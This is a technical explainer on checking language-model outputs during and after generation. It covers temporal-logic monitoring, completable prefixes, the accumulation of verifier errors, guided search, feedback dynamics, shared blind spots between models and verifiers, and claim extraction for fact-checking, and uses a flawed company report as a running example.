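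### Four requirements for the company report

The same classes apply to the company report, in which sentence 2 gives operating costs of €42 million instead of €24 million. Suppose the report may have at most twelve sentences and only sentences 1, 2, 5 and 9 contain figures. Sentence 3 gives the source for the figures in sentences 1 and 2, and sentence 10 gives the source for those in sentences 5 and 9. Sentence 7 warns that the company depends on a single supplier.

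| Requirement | Kind | Earliest possible fail | Earliest possible pass | Verdict on this report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence contradicts the accounts | Safety | After any sentence | At the end | Fail after sentence 2 |
| At least one sentence mentions a risk | Co-safety | At the end | After any sentence | Pass after sentence 7 |
| A source follows every figure | Response | At the end | At the end | Pass after sentence 12 |
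| The report as a whole is balanced | Judgement of the complete text | Usually at the end | Usually at the end | Depends on the judge, after sentence 12 |

A verifier that has the company's accounts can reject the report as inaccurate after sentence 2, but not partway through that sentence. After the words "Operating costs of €42 million", the model could still continue with "appeared in the budget, but the company spent only €24 million". If sentence 2 were correct, the verifier could not pass the report until it was finished, because any later sentence could still contradict the accounts.

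The fail after sentence 2 is permanent only because the requirement applies to each sentence. If the requirement were only that the reader ends up with the right figures, the model could write in sentence 3 that costs were €24 million, not €42 million, and the prefix ending at sentence 2 would not be bad. This matters for reasoning models, which often write a wrong step and then correct it. If the user cares only about the final answer, a verifier that fails every wrong step is stricter than the user's requirement.

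By contrast, a verifier can confirm that a report meets the requirement to mention a risk before the report is finished. Sentence 7 mentions one, so the verifier can stop checking for it there, because nothing later can undo the pass. If a report mentions no risk, the verifier can confirm the failure only at the end. A verifier that reported a failure after sentence 3 would raise a false alarm, since the model still had nine sentences in which to mention a risk.

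The requirement that every figure has a source is a response property, like the requirement that every request gets an answer. Every figure has a source by the end of sentence 10, but the verdict is still undecided because sentence 11 or 12 could introduce another figure that needs one.

A deadline would allow a verdict sooner. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a rule that an alarm must sound within a fixed number of steps, which a monitor can check by looking only at past events. If a source had to follow within two sentences, the figure in sentence 5 would fail the report after sentence 7. The deadline turns a response property into a safety property. But this report would fail even though it would have given all its sources by sentence 10, so a deadline makes sense only if late sources are a problem.

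Whether a report is balanced depends on the whole text, and so does whether several correct sentences together mislead the reader. A simple rule can still allow an early verdict if the length has a limit. Suppose a report can have at most twelve sentences, and the numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones may differ by at most two. If the first eight sentences are all favourable, four unfavourable ones would still leave a difference of four, so the report fails after sentence 8. If the first ten are evenly split, the last two can't create a difference of more than two, so it passes after sentence 10. A human reader's idea of balance is more complicated than this count, and a verifier that tries to apply that idea early has to predict what the remaining sentences will contain.

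These definitions assume that the monitor reads every event correctly. This is often reasonable for programs, where an event can be a function call or a sensor reading. For text, something must first decide whether sentence 7 mentions a risk. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, a system that treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and converts messages into true-or-false statements before it applies its rules. The theory covers only the rules, so a mistake in the conversion can make a permanent verdict wrong.

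### What changes because outputs end

A language model's output ends, unlike the traces in the standard definitions. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) notes that a monitor can then reach a final verdict either early, if the prefix already determines it, or when the trace ends and the monitor can evaluate all of it. A post hoc verifier with the necessary evidence and a precise definition of balance can therefore in principle decide all four requirements for the company report, so the remaining question is how early a verdict can be reached.

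The verifier has to know that the text has ended. Aceto and colleagues prove that when traces may stop at any point, a monitor can decide every case, both satisfying and violating, for only two trivial requirements, the one that every trace meets and the one that no trace meets. The empty trace is a possible trace, so the monitor must give a verdict before reading anything. Because verdicts are permanent, that verdict then applies to every trace. Language models avoid this problem by producing a special token to mark the end of a text, after which there are no more continuations to consider.

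This also explains why two papers appear to disagree about which requirements can be monitored. Pinisetty and colleagues call "every request is acknowledged" non-monitorable, even though their traces are finite. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) states that every requirement in a standard logic for finite traces is monitorable. In Pinisetty and colleagues' definition, the monitor receives no signal that the trace has ended, so it must always allow for another unanswered request. Winkler and colleagues' monitor also reports whether the requirement would hold if the trace ended now, and that result becomes final when the trace ends.

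Winkler and colleagues, like De Giacomo and colleagues, therefore use four verdicts. They keep the permanent pass and fail but divide "undecided" into "satisfied so far" and "violated so far". In the company report, the requirement for sources is "violated so far" after sentence 1 and "satisfied so far" after sentence 3. It returns to "violated so far" at sentence 5 and stays there until sentence 10 supplies the missing source.

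These provisional verdicts are useful when a token limit might cut off the output, because they give the result for the text as it stands. But a controller that treats "violated so far" as a fail would wrongly interrupt the company report after sentence 1, before the model could name a source.

Waiting until the output is finished removes uncertainty about what the model will write, but it doesn't supply missing evidence. Bollig illustrates this with systems whose errors an observer can't see directly. In one, a visible signal always appears two steps after an error, so the observer can infer the error from the signal. In another, everything visible after an error looks the same as it would without one, so the observer can never tell that the error happened.

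A verifier that sees only the text cannot detect the digit swap in the company report. A company whose costs really were €42 million could have exactly the same report, so no further text would let the verifier tell the two companies apart.

### Prefixes that can still become correct

A prefix is completable if at least one continuation would turn it into a correct output. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, write this as

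$$\text{completable}(\omega, \Phi) = \exists \omega'.\ \Phi(\omega\omega')$$

where ω is the prefix, ω′ is a continuation, which may be empty, and Φ is the requirement. A prefix is thus completable exactly when it is not bad. This is different from having nothing wrong so far, because a prefix can look wrong and be completable, or look right and not be.

Nagy and colleagues built ChopChop to stop a model from writing code that it can no longer complete correctly. In their example, `1 + myString` would normally be an error as a complete expression, because it adds a number to a piece of text. But the model might continue it to `1 + myString.length`, which adds 1 to the number of characters in the text and is valid. A verifier that rejected the unfinished version would then raise a false alarm.

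ChopChop's main example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. The prefix `1+2` can still become valid, even though 2 is even, because the model can add digits and write `1+221`. If the model writes another plus sign instead, the 2 is complete and no continuation can repair the sum. ChopChop therefore allows another digit after `1+2` but blocks a plus sign.

Winkler and colleagues give an example of a prefix that looks right but can't be completed. A sequence of whole numbers must always increase and must contain the number 2. If it starts with 0 and 3, the numbers have increased as required, but the 2 can no longer appear because every later number must be greater than 3. A monitor that tracks the two conditions without considering how they interact would treat the sequence as still completable.

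An unfinished text may still be able to meet each of its requirements separately but not all of them together. Suppose a company report must mention a risk and give the source of the figure in sentence 9, both by the end of sentence 12, and the house style allows only one topic per sentence. If the first eleven sentences do neither, sentence 12 can do only one. Separate verifiers for the two requirements would each return "undecided", even though the report can no longer meet both. Amjad and colleagues describe the general problem that a monitor can't always work out the verdict on a combined requirement from the verdicts on its parts.

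The method called progression avoids this problem by tracking everything the remaining text has to do. After each event, the monitor replaces the whole requirement with the part still outstanding. After eleven sentences of the report above, that part would be "mention a risk, give a source for sentence 9, and use at most one sentence". The monitor then gives a verdict of fail if no continuation could satisfy the outstanding part, and pass if every continuation would.

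The alternative is to build an automaton in advance. An automaton is a diagram of states, each with a verdict attached. Winkler and colleagues found that, on test problems without arithmetic, progression handled 18 percent more problems than the automaton did, because building the automaton took too long for large requirements. On problems that both methods could handle, the automaton was about twice as fast. An automaton built once could therefore suit a developer who applies the same small set of rules to many outputs.

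Researchers have built similar tests for program code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes automata in which every reachable state can still lead to a valid program, so a prefix is completable if such an automaton can read it. *AGDecode* (2026) instead uses a constraint solver to search for a completion without semantic errors, and abandons the prefix if the solver proves that none exists.

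A prefix can be completable even if the model is unlikely to complete it correctly. In ordinary prose, almost any prefix is completable if later text may correct earlier errors. But the failed solutions that Jeon and colleagues examined had points after which the model rarely reached a correct answer, even if a correct continuation still existed. A developer deciding whether to return to an earlier point needs an estimate of the model's chance of success, which the formal definition doesn't provide.

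### Why a prefix can be harder to check than a finished output

Checking a finished output requires one test of the requirement, whereas checking whether a prefix is completable may require a search through all its possible continuations. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, show how large the difference can be with the knapsack problem. There are D items with whole-number weights X₁ to X_D, and a target c. The model writes a string of D digits, where a 1 includes an item and a 0 leaves it out. The output is correct if

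$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i X_i = c$$

where a_i is the digit for item i. Checking a finished string takes only simple addition.

For example, a model goes through five projects in order and decides which ones a company should fund. They cost €5, €8, €11, €13 and €17 million, and the company must spend exactly €30 million. The model accepts the €5 million project and rejects the €8 million one. This prefix already can't be completed correctly, because no combination of the other three projects costs the remaining €25 million. The error is easy to miss because those three together cost €41 million, more than enough to use up the budget. If the model had accepted the first two projects, it could have reached €30 million by adding the €17 million one.

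A verifier can try all eight combinations when three projects are left, but with 50 left there are more than a quadrillion. Botta and colleagues prove that producing a correct string is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

Checking prefixes perfectly is therefore NP-hard too. With a fast, perfect prefix verifier, a program could build a solution one digit at a time, testing 0 and 1 at each position and keeping a digit that leaves the prefix completable. It would find a D-digit solution, if one exists, in at most 2D calls to the verifier, and so would solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

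The result concerns the worst case. Botta and colleagues note that the knapsack problem is only "weakly" NP-hard, so it is manageable when the numbers are small. In the example, a program can go through the projects and record which totals from 0 to 30 are possible, without listing every combination. This method becomes impractical when the target has many digits, because there are too many totals to record. The theorem therefore shows that a prefix can be hard to check even when the finished output is easy to check, but it doesn't show that this happens with ordinary reports.

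For some requirements, no algorithm can always decide whether a prefix can be completed correctly. Nagy and colleagues point out that this can be true even when a program can check every finished output. The program can test any single continuation, but there are infinitely many, and if none is correct the search may never end. Winkler and colleagues' monitoring problem is also undecidable in general once requirements include arithmetic.

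Practical systems therefore use approximate checks, and wrongly rejecting a prefix has different consequences from wrongly accepting one. ChopChop's check for type errors, such as adding a number to text, never rejects a prefix that can be completed correctly, but it sometimes lets the model continue from one that can't. No algorithm can avoid both mistakes for this task. Nagy and colleagues also test the finished program, so wrongly accepting a prefix wastes time but doesn't lead to an invalid result. Wrongly rejecting a prefix could make the system discard the beginning of a correct program, and the final test couldn't recover that program because the model would never have finished writing it.

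When a requirement can't be expressed as exact rules, developers can train a verifier to estimate whether a prefix can still lead to a valid output. Botta and colleagues trained one for a model that wrote test cases for Python functions. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a valid completion exists. They caution that its accuracy probably depends on how much a prefix differs from those in its training data. An early error can produce an unfamiliar prefix, so the verifier may be least reliable after such errors, when it is most needed.

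## How a verifier's own mistakes add up during generation

With a perfect verifier, checking every prefix can turn a hopeless search into an easy one. Botta and colleagues show this with a model that writes strings of D bits, choosing 0 or 1 at random each time. Only the string of D zeros is correct, and each bit takes one call to the model. Under generate-and-test, the model writes an average of 2^D whole strings before one is correct. If a perfect verifier checks every prefix, the system discards a wrong bit immediately and draws again, so each position takes two draws on average. The expected numbers of model calls are:

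$$\text{checking whole strings: } 2^D \cdot D \qquad\qquad \text{checking every prefix: } 2D$$

For D = 20, generate-and-test needs about 21 million calls, while generation with prefix checks needs 40. The gap is so large because the model writes the correct bit only half the time. If it wrote the correct bit 95 percent of the time, generate-and-test would need about 56 calls and generation with prefix checks about 21.

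If the verifier gives the wrong verdict on 1 percent of its checks, at random, about 18 percent of the strings will contain a wrong bit. If a reliable final check rejects these strings and the system starts again, the average rises from 40 calls to about 260, still a tiny fraction of 21 million.

Extra attempts can make up for a verifier's random mistakes, but not if it always gives the same verdict on the same prefix, as a program or a trained scorer usually does. The correct string has 20 prefixes, counting the complete string. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each, there is an 18 percent chance that the verifier rejects at least one of them. If it does, the system will never produce the correct string, however often it tries.

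### False alarms over many checks

A post hoc verifier has one opportunity to reject a correct output, while an interleaved verifier has one at every check. If each check of correct text raises a false alarm with probability f, and the checks are independent, then over n checks

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If a verifier has a 1 percent false alarm rate on each check, it has a 33 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm over 40 checks. To keep the overall chance at 1 percent, the rate per check would need to be about 0.025 percent.

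A verifier's false alarms, like the model's own errors, are rarely independent. Depending on how they cluster, they could affect from 1 to 40 percent of correct outputs, so a developer has to measure them over whole outputs.

Repeated checks reduce misses. If a verifier rereads the whole prefix at each check and has an independent 50 percent chance of overlooking an error each time, it will miss that error four times in a row only about 6 percent of the time.

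When the verifier is a language model, a false alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models detect that a chain of reasoning omits a necessary premise. With a generic prompt, they detected 31 percent of omissions. With a prompt that listed the types of error, they detected 79 percent. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound chains with either prompt. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they detected 90 percent but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. At a false alarm rate of 20 percent, five independent checks would raise at least one false alarm in 67 percent of correct outputs.

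Statisticians have a method for this problem, which also arises when researchers look at the results of a trial repeatedly before it ends. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply it to AI agents. They aim to limit the probability that a run which would have ended in a correct answer ever triggers an alarm, no matter how many steps it takes. From past runs with known outcomes, they estimate how much more typical the verifier's scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

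$$M_t = \frac{p(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{the run fails})}{p(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{the run succeeds})}$$

S_1 to S_t are the scores after each step. In successful runs, the average of this ratio stays at 1, so it seldom becomes large. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. An alarm at a ratio of 20 would stop at most 5 percent of successful runs, even after thousands of checks. In practice the ratio is only an estimate, so the threshold is set from the highest values it reached in past successful runs.

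The team tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40 percent. Stopping whenever the verifier's estimated chance of success fell below 0.4 caught 84 percent of failing runs but stopped 60 percent of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78 percent and stopped 31 percent. Calibrating a threshold for the raw scores, without the ratio, stopped 12 percent of successful runs but caught 36 percent of failing ones.

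These alarms end a run without repairing it, so they save computation but lower accuracy. On a mathematics benchmark, E-valuator used 84 percent of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57 to 49 percent. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble past ones. If the model receives feedback after a failed check and continues, later scores may follow a different pattern, and the developer would need to calibrate on runs that include the feedback.

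### Small scoring errors in long outputs

A verifier that returns scores can distort an output without any sign of an error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that choose each next piece of text in proportion to the model's probability for it times the verifier's score for the resulting prefix. The ideal score is the probability that the model will finish the prefix correctly. With ideal scores, the system produces each correct output as often as it appears among the model's own correct outputs.

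In their example, a model writes H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability, and an output is correct if it contains no c. A prefix of h letters without a c should have a score of (2/3)^(H−h), because each remaining letter has a two-thirds chance of being acceptable. With these scores, the system never chooses c and chooses a and b equally often. Now let the verifier overrate every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. The probability of choosing a becomes

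$$P(a) = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0.1, the chance that each letter is an a is 52.4 percent. No score is off by more than 10 percent, however long the prefix, but the system uses a new score for every letter and the small biases add up. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with √H. In 100 letters, the expected number of a's is 52.4 instead of 50, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is 5. In 10,000 letters, it is 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50. Someone who counted the letters could then almost always tell the distorted outputs from the ideal ones. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum.

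All of these strings are still correct, since none contains a c, so the distortion matters most when a user wants a representative variety of outputs, such as test cases for a program. Even a perfect pass-or-fail verifier can cause some distortion. Botta and colleagues consider random strings of bits that must contain at least one 0. A prefix verifier doesn't intervene until the last bit, when it forces a 0 if all the other bits are 1. The string of 1s ending in 0 therefore appears twice as often as any other.

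In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the verifier's mistakes do make the outputs worse. The system should produce about 73 percent ones and 27 percent zeros, but the verifier's score always lags one digit behind, so it reflects each digit only after the system has moved on to the next. When the system chooses a digit, the score is the same for both options, and it picks each half the time.

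The team's remedy, VGB, lets the system go back at random. At each move, the system either adds a letter or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a letter is the same as before, and the weight for deleting one is the score of the current prefix. The system is therefore more likely to enter an overrated prefix, but also more likely to delete its last letter. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, when the last letter is an a, the system deletes it in 51.2 percent of moves, compared with 48.8 percent when it is a b, except near the ends of the string. If the scores of finished strings are exact, these effects cancel out, and with enough moves the system gets as close as desired to the ideal distribution.

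Going back this often takes a lot of computation. With ideal scores, VGB deletes a letter as often as it adds one, so it moves back and forth on its way to the end of the text. The number of moves required by the proof grows roughly with H³, or with H² under a known modification. For a text of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million. A developer could reduce the number of moves by treating a whole sentence as one step.

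The experiments use small models and narrow tasks. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reproduced the ideal distribution of lengths better than step-by-step choice did, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The share of distinct test cases was about 37 percent with both methods. The experiments support the theory that backtracking limits distortion, but they don't show that it requires little enough computation to be practical for long texts.

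### Correct paths that a verifier discards

In mathematical reasoning, developers often use a verifier's scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. In beam search, the model proposes next steps, the system keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions and discards the rest, and the process repeats. If each selection independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping at least one partial solution that can succeed, the chance that one remains after ten selections is about 60 percent.

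Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling complete solutions, counting a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was correct. On school mathematics problems, search guided by a step scorer was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and was about 5 points behind at 32. On harder competition problems, search guided by a scorer trained to predict the final result lost its lead at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

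To find the cause, Yu and colleagues sampled several continuations of each partial solution and counted it as valid if any of them reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches, the verifier had at some stage discarded every valid partial solution available. Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, raised the share of selections that kept a valid one by up to about 12 percentage points. On the hardest problems, even a nearly uniform random choice did better than always keeping the highest-scoring candidates.

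Yu and colleagues' method of counting solved problems favours independent sampling, because it assumes that someone can recognise the correct solution among all 32. That assumption is reasonable for formal proofs, which a program can check, but in other cases an imperfect verifier also has to choose the final answer.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used the same scorer on 23 mathematics benchmarks either to guide a search or to choose among eight complete solutions (best-of-N). Best-of-N averaged 72.7 percent accuracy and the best version of beam search 71.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The search methods generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct 79.8 percent of the time, so the scorer's mistakes lowered accuracy by about seven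 points even when it judged only finished work.

The correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute this difference to poor estimates of early steps. However, the correlation would be somewhat lower early on even with perfect estimates, because more of the outcome still depends on chance. In either case, discarding a partial solution based on an early score is riskier because the score is less informative about the result.

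Both experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that larger verifiers might make fewer of these mistakes. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, still lists unreliable scoring and heavy computation as the two main obstacles to guided search, and notes that extra exploration can reduce accuracy when the scores are flawed.

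### When feedback does more harm than good

When a check fails, many systems give the model feedback, which it may or may not follow. In these systems, a false alarm does harm only if the feedback leads the model to spoil correct text. To model this, Bhat and colleagues treat the text as either compliant, meaning it breaks no rule, or non-compliant. Without feedback, compliant text becomes non-compliant at the next step with probability δ, and non-compliant text recovers with probability γ.

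In the long run, the text must enter and leave each state equally often. If q is the long-run probability of compliance, then qδ = (1 − q)γ, which gives

$$q = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\delta}$$

With an error rate of 0.02 and an unaided recovery rate of 0.05, long-run compliance is 0.05/0.07, or 71 percent.

Feedback changes both rates. Let f be the false alarm rate and s the probability that compliant text stays compliant after a false alarm. Let d be the probability that the verifier detects non-compliant text and r the probability that feedback then repairs it. When the verifier stays silent, the original rates apply. The new rates of leaving compliance and returning to it are

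$$\delta' = (1-f)\,\delta + f\,(1-s) \qquad\qquad \gamma' = d\,r + (1-d)\,\gamma$$

and long-run compliance is γ′/(γ′ + δ′). The table applies this to two invented verifiers.

| | No feedback | Accurate verifier | Inaccurate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate (f) | – | 1% | 20% |
| Text stays compliant after a false alarm (s) | – | 90% | 50% |
| Detection rate (d) | – | 80% | 50% |
| Feedback repairs a detected violation (r) | – | 60% | 20% |
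| Rate of leaving compliance | 2% | 2.08% | 11.6% |
| Rate of returning to compliance | 5% | 49% | 12.5% |
| Long-run compliance | 71% | 96% | 52% |

The inaccurate verifier raises the model's recovery rate from 5 to 12.5 percent, but its false alarms increase the rate of new violations almost sixfold. As a result, the text is compliant less often than with no verifier. If the text starts out compliant, the probability that it is compliant just 12 steps later is 83 percent without feedback and 54 percent with the inaccurate verifier.

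Bhat and colleagues prove that feedback helps in the long run if γ′/δ′ is at least γ/δ. Substituting the two rates and rearranging gives a condition that is easier to interpret:

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\delta}\; f\,(1-\delta-s) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\gamma+\delta}\; d\,(r-\gamma)$$

The left side is the harm from false alarms, which equals the probability that the text is compliant without feedback, times the false alarm rate, times the extra risk that each false alarm creates. The right side is the benefit, which equals the probability that the text is non-compliant, times the detection rate, times the improvement in the chance of repair.

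A better language model needs a more accurate verifier, because more of its text is correct and can trigger false alarms. If the inaccurate verifier's other values stay the same, feedback helps only when the false alarm rate is at most 6.25 percent. Reducing the language model's error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would lower that limit to 0.6 percent.

If the model never recovers from a violation without feedback (γ = 0), any feedback that sometimes repairs violations helps in the long run, because text generated without it eventually becomes non-compliant and stays that way. But feedback can still harm a short output. With the inaccurate verifier's values and an error rate of 0.02, feedback would start to help only at step 39.

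The main text of the interwhen paper defines compliance as the verifier detecting no violation. Taken literally, this definition means the verifier can never raise a false alarm or miss a violation. The proofs in the appendix instead define compliance as actually following the rules, and the formulas make sense only with that definition.

Bhat and colleagues also estimated the rates for two rules in 114 customer-support tasks. Their verifier programs made no mistakes on these rules, and feedback repaired every violation, which raised compliance from 62 to 100 percent. The direction of this change matches the prediction, but without false alarms the experiment can't test the harmful case. The prediction also assumes that the rates stay constant. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on failed solutions, the chance of recovery dropped after certain points, which suggests that the rates change.

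### Hypotheses mistaken for errors

Reasoning models write many provisional statements that are false. A proof by contradiction, for example, begins by assuming something false. While preparing the company report, a model might write, "Costs could be €42 million, but the items add up to 24, so the scan must be misleading." A lookup that ran after the first clause would interrupt the model just before it corrected itself.

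Common training methods for step scorers do not account for a model recovering from a false step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels a prefix as wrong if it contains any logical error. Every longer prefix is then labeled wrong too, so the scorer's task is to find the first error. This makes sense for solutions in which each step builds on the last, but it fails when the model abandons or corrects a false step, because the rest of the reasoning no longer depends on that step.

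*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three open scorers. All the test solutions had correct final answers, but those in one set contained mistakes that the model then corrected. The table shows how often each scorer judged the solution correct.

| Scorer | No errors | Errors that the model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
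| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The team then trained a new scorer on 1.7 million examples with different labels. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. The new scorer's F1, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best existing scorer. But when the scorers chose among eight candidates at every step, the new one raised accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark only from 74.0 to 75.0 percent.

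Better labels may help less during generation than afterwards, because a verifier has to score a false statement before the model has corrected it. At that point, a hypothesis that the model will reject can look the same as an error that it will build on. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) describes a related problem, in which standard scorers penalise exploratory paths that don't immediately inspire high confidence.

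Many reasoning errors are also harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 pieces of reasoning that contained an error but reached the correct answer. Eight of the errors were in exploratory passages or had been repaired, seven concerned side claims, seven were numerical slips that didn't affect the conclusion, and only two undermined the argument. The sample excludes errors that led to a wrong answer, so it can't show how often errors are harmless in general. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) likewise found errors that the later reasoning never used, and concluded that judging the validity of individual steps is a poor way to predict whether the final answer is correct.

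A verifier can reduce these false alarms by returning "undecided" on a statement until the model relies on it, for instance by using it in a calculation or repeating it in the answer. The verifier then catches real errors a few steps later. If the user needs every step to be valid, as in a published proof, the verifier should check the final version of the argument, and the exploratory reasoning can stay as it is.

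### Blind spots shared with the model

Repeated checks reduce misses only if the verifier has a real chance of catching the error each time. Models often overlook their own mistakes, and a verifier that is similar to the model that wrote the text may overlook the same ones.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates this effect in questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, which included some from every model, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, each verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted 20 percent of other models' wrong answers would accept 37 to 68 percent of its own. Each judgment took place in a fresh context, so starting a new session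 does not remove the problem.

Related models share some of these weaknesses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from their own model family. They also accepted more wrong solutions when the other model's solutions were more similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from a verifier from another family.

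The two-state model shows why blind spots matter more than an average detection rate suggests. In the model, the accurate verifier has a new 80 percent chance of detecting an error at every step, so a missed error rarely survives for long. If the verifier instead always detects 80 percent of new errors and never detects the other 20 percent, the undetectable errors persist until the model recovers unaided, at a rate of 5 percent per step. Long-run compliance then falls from 96 to 90 percent, making the text non-compliant about two and a half times as often.

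A different model helps more when its errors are less similar to the first model's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time on a question with four options. More accurate models also had more similar errors.

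*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as verifiers and found that the cases they misjudged overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, since models can give similar wrong answers to questions and still make different mistakes when judging someone else's work. Combining different verifiers could therefore reduce misses, but a system that intervenes whenever any one of them returns a fail also acts on every verifier's false alarms.

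As the writing model improves, its remaining errors may become harder to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked individual steps of difficult mathematics. All three found errors more easily in work by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in work by the other two. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) similarly predicts that a cheap verifier's blind spot will grow as the model it checks improves, and recommends choosing a verifier that fails in different ways from the model.

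Outside evidence can provide that difference only if it is independent of the original mistake. If the lookup for the company report used the same bad scan that caused the writing model's mistake, it would also return €42 million, and the verifier would pass the sentence at every check.

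## Checking factual claims in prose, sentence by sentence or in the finished draft

Systems that check prose begin by turning sentences into claims they can test by searching, either after every sentence or once the draft is finished. A verifier can look up "operating costs in 2025 were €24 million" in a company's accounts, but it can't check "they rose 20 percent from the year before" until the claim includes what rose and in which year.

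### Turning sentences into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which follows the usual steps. A program splits the text into sentences, and a language model removes anything unverifiable, such as opinions. The model then looks for expressions with more than one possible meaning, such as "they" or "next year", and settles the meaning if readers of the surrounding text would probably agree on it. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence. Finally, the model divides each remaining sentence into separate claims and adds any missing context.

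The filtering step matters because prose contains examples and hypothetical cases that the writer does not present as fact. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating these as claims may penalise a text unfairly. There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing a sentence into claims. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state but also implies that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson cite earlier work in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking.

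Suppose the model had read the accounts correctly and written in sentence 5 of the company report, "They rose 20 percent from the year before." The claim to check is "The company's operating costs rose 20 percent between 2024 and 2025", which takes its subject from sentence 2 and its dates from the report's title. A careless extraction might instead produce "Costs rose 20 percent." If marketing costs rose 35 percent, the verifier could compare the claim with that line of the accounts and raise a false alarm. In the faulty report, where sentence 5 gives a rise of 110 percent, a similarly vague claim could lead the verifier to miss the error if some other cost happened to rise by that much.

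A claim can also look complete but lack the context needed to understand it. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a text says that on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations." A search might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the verifier would then reject a true sentence. But "the court" that halted the Florida recount in Bush's election needs no further explanation, because only one court fits.

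They test for missing context by checking the claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The omission matters if the verdict changes. They add that even an unchanged verdict can rest on the wrong evidence. If a text calls the political adviser Stephen Miller "the architect" of an immigration policy, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" could confirm the claim with a page about a man who designs buildings.

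Claimify can give the model sentences from both before and after the one it is examining, whereas an interleaved verifier has only the earlier ones. Suppose sentence 2 correctly gives operating costs of €24 million, and sentence 3 explains that the figures cover the parent company without its subsidiaries. A verifier that checks sentence 2 immediately might compare it with the costs of the whole group and wrongly flag it as an error. It could avoid this by staying one sentence behind the model, but corrections would then come slightly later.

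### Asking questions about a finished draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method (CoVe) for checking a draft after it is finished. The model writes a complete draft, then lists questions that would test the draft's factual claims. It answers the questions and uses the answers to revise the draft. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the revision omits her name.

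The team compared ways of answering the questions. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the "two-step" version, it answers them in a new prompt containing only the questions. The "factored" version uses a separate prompt for each question. The table gives the share of listed names that were correct when Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, answered questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?"

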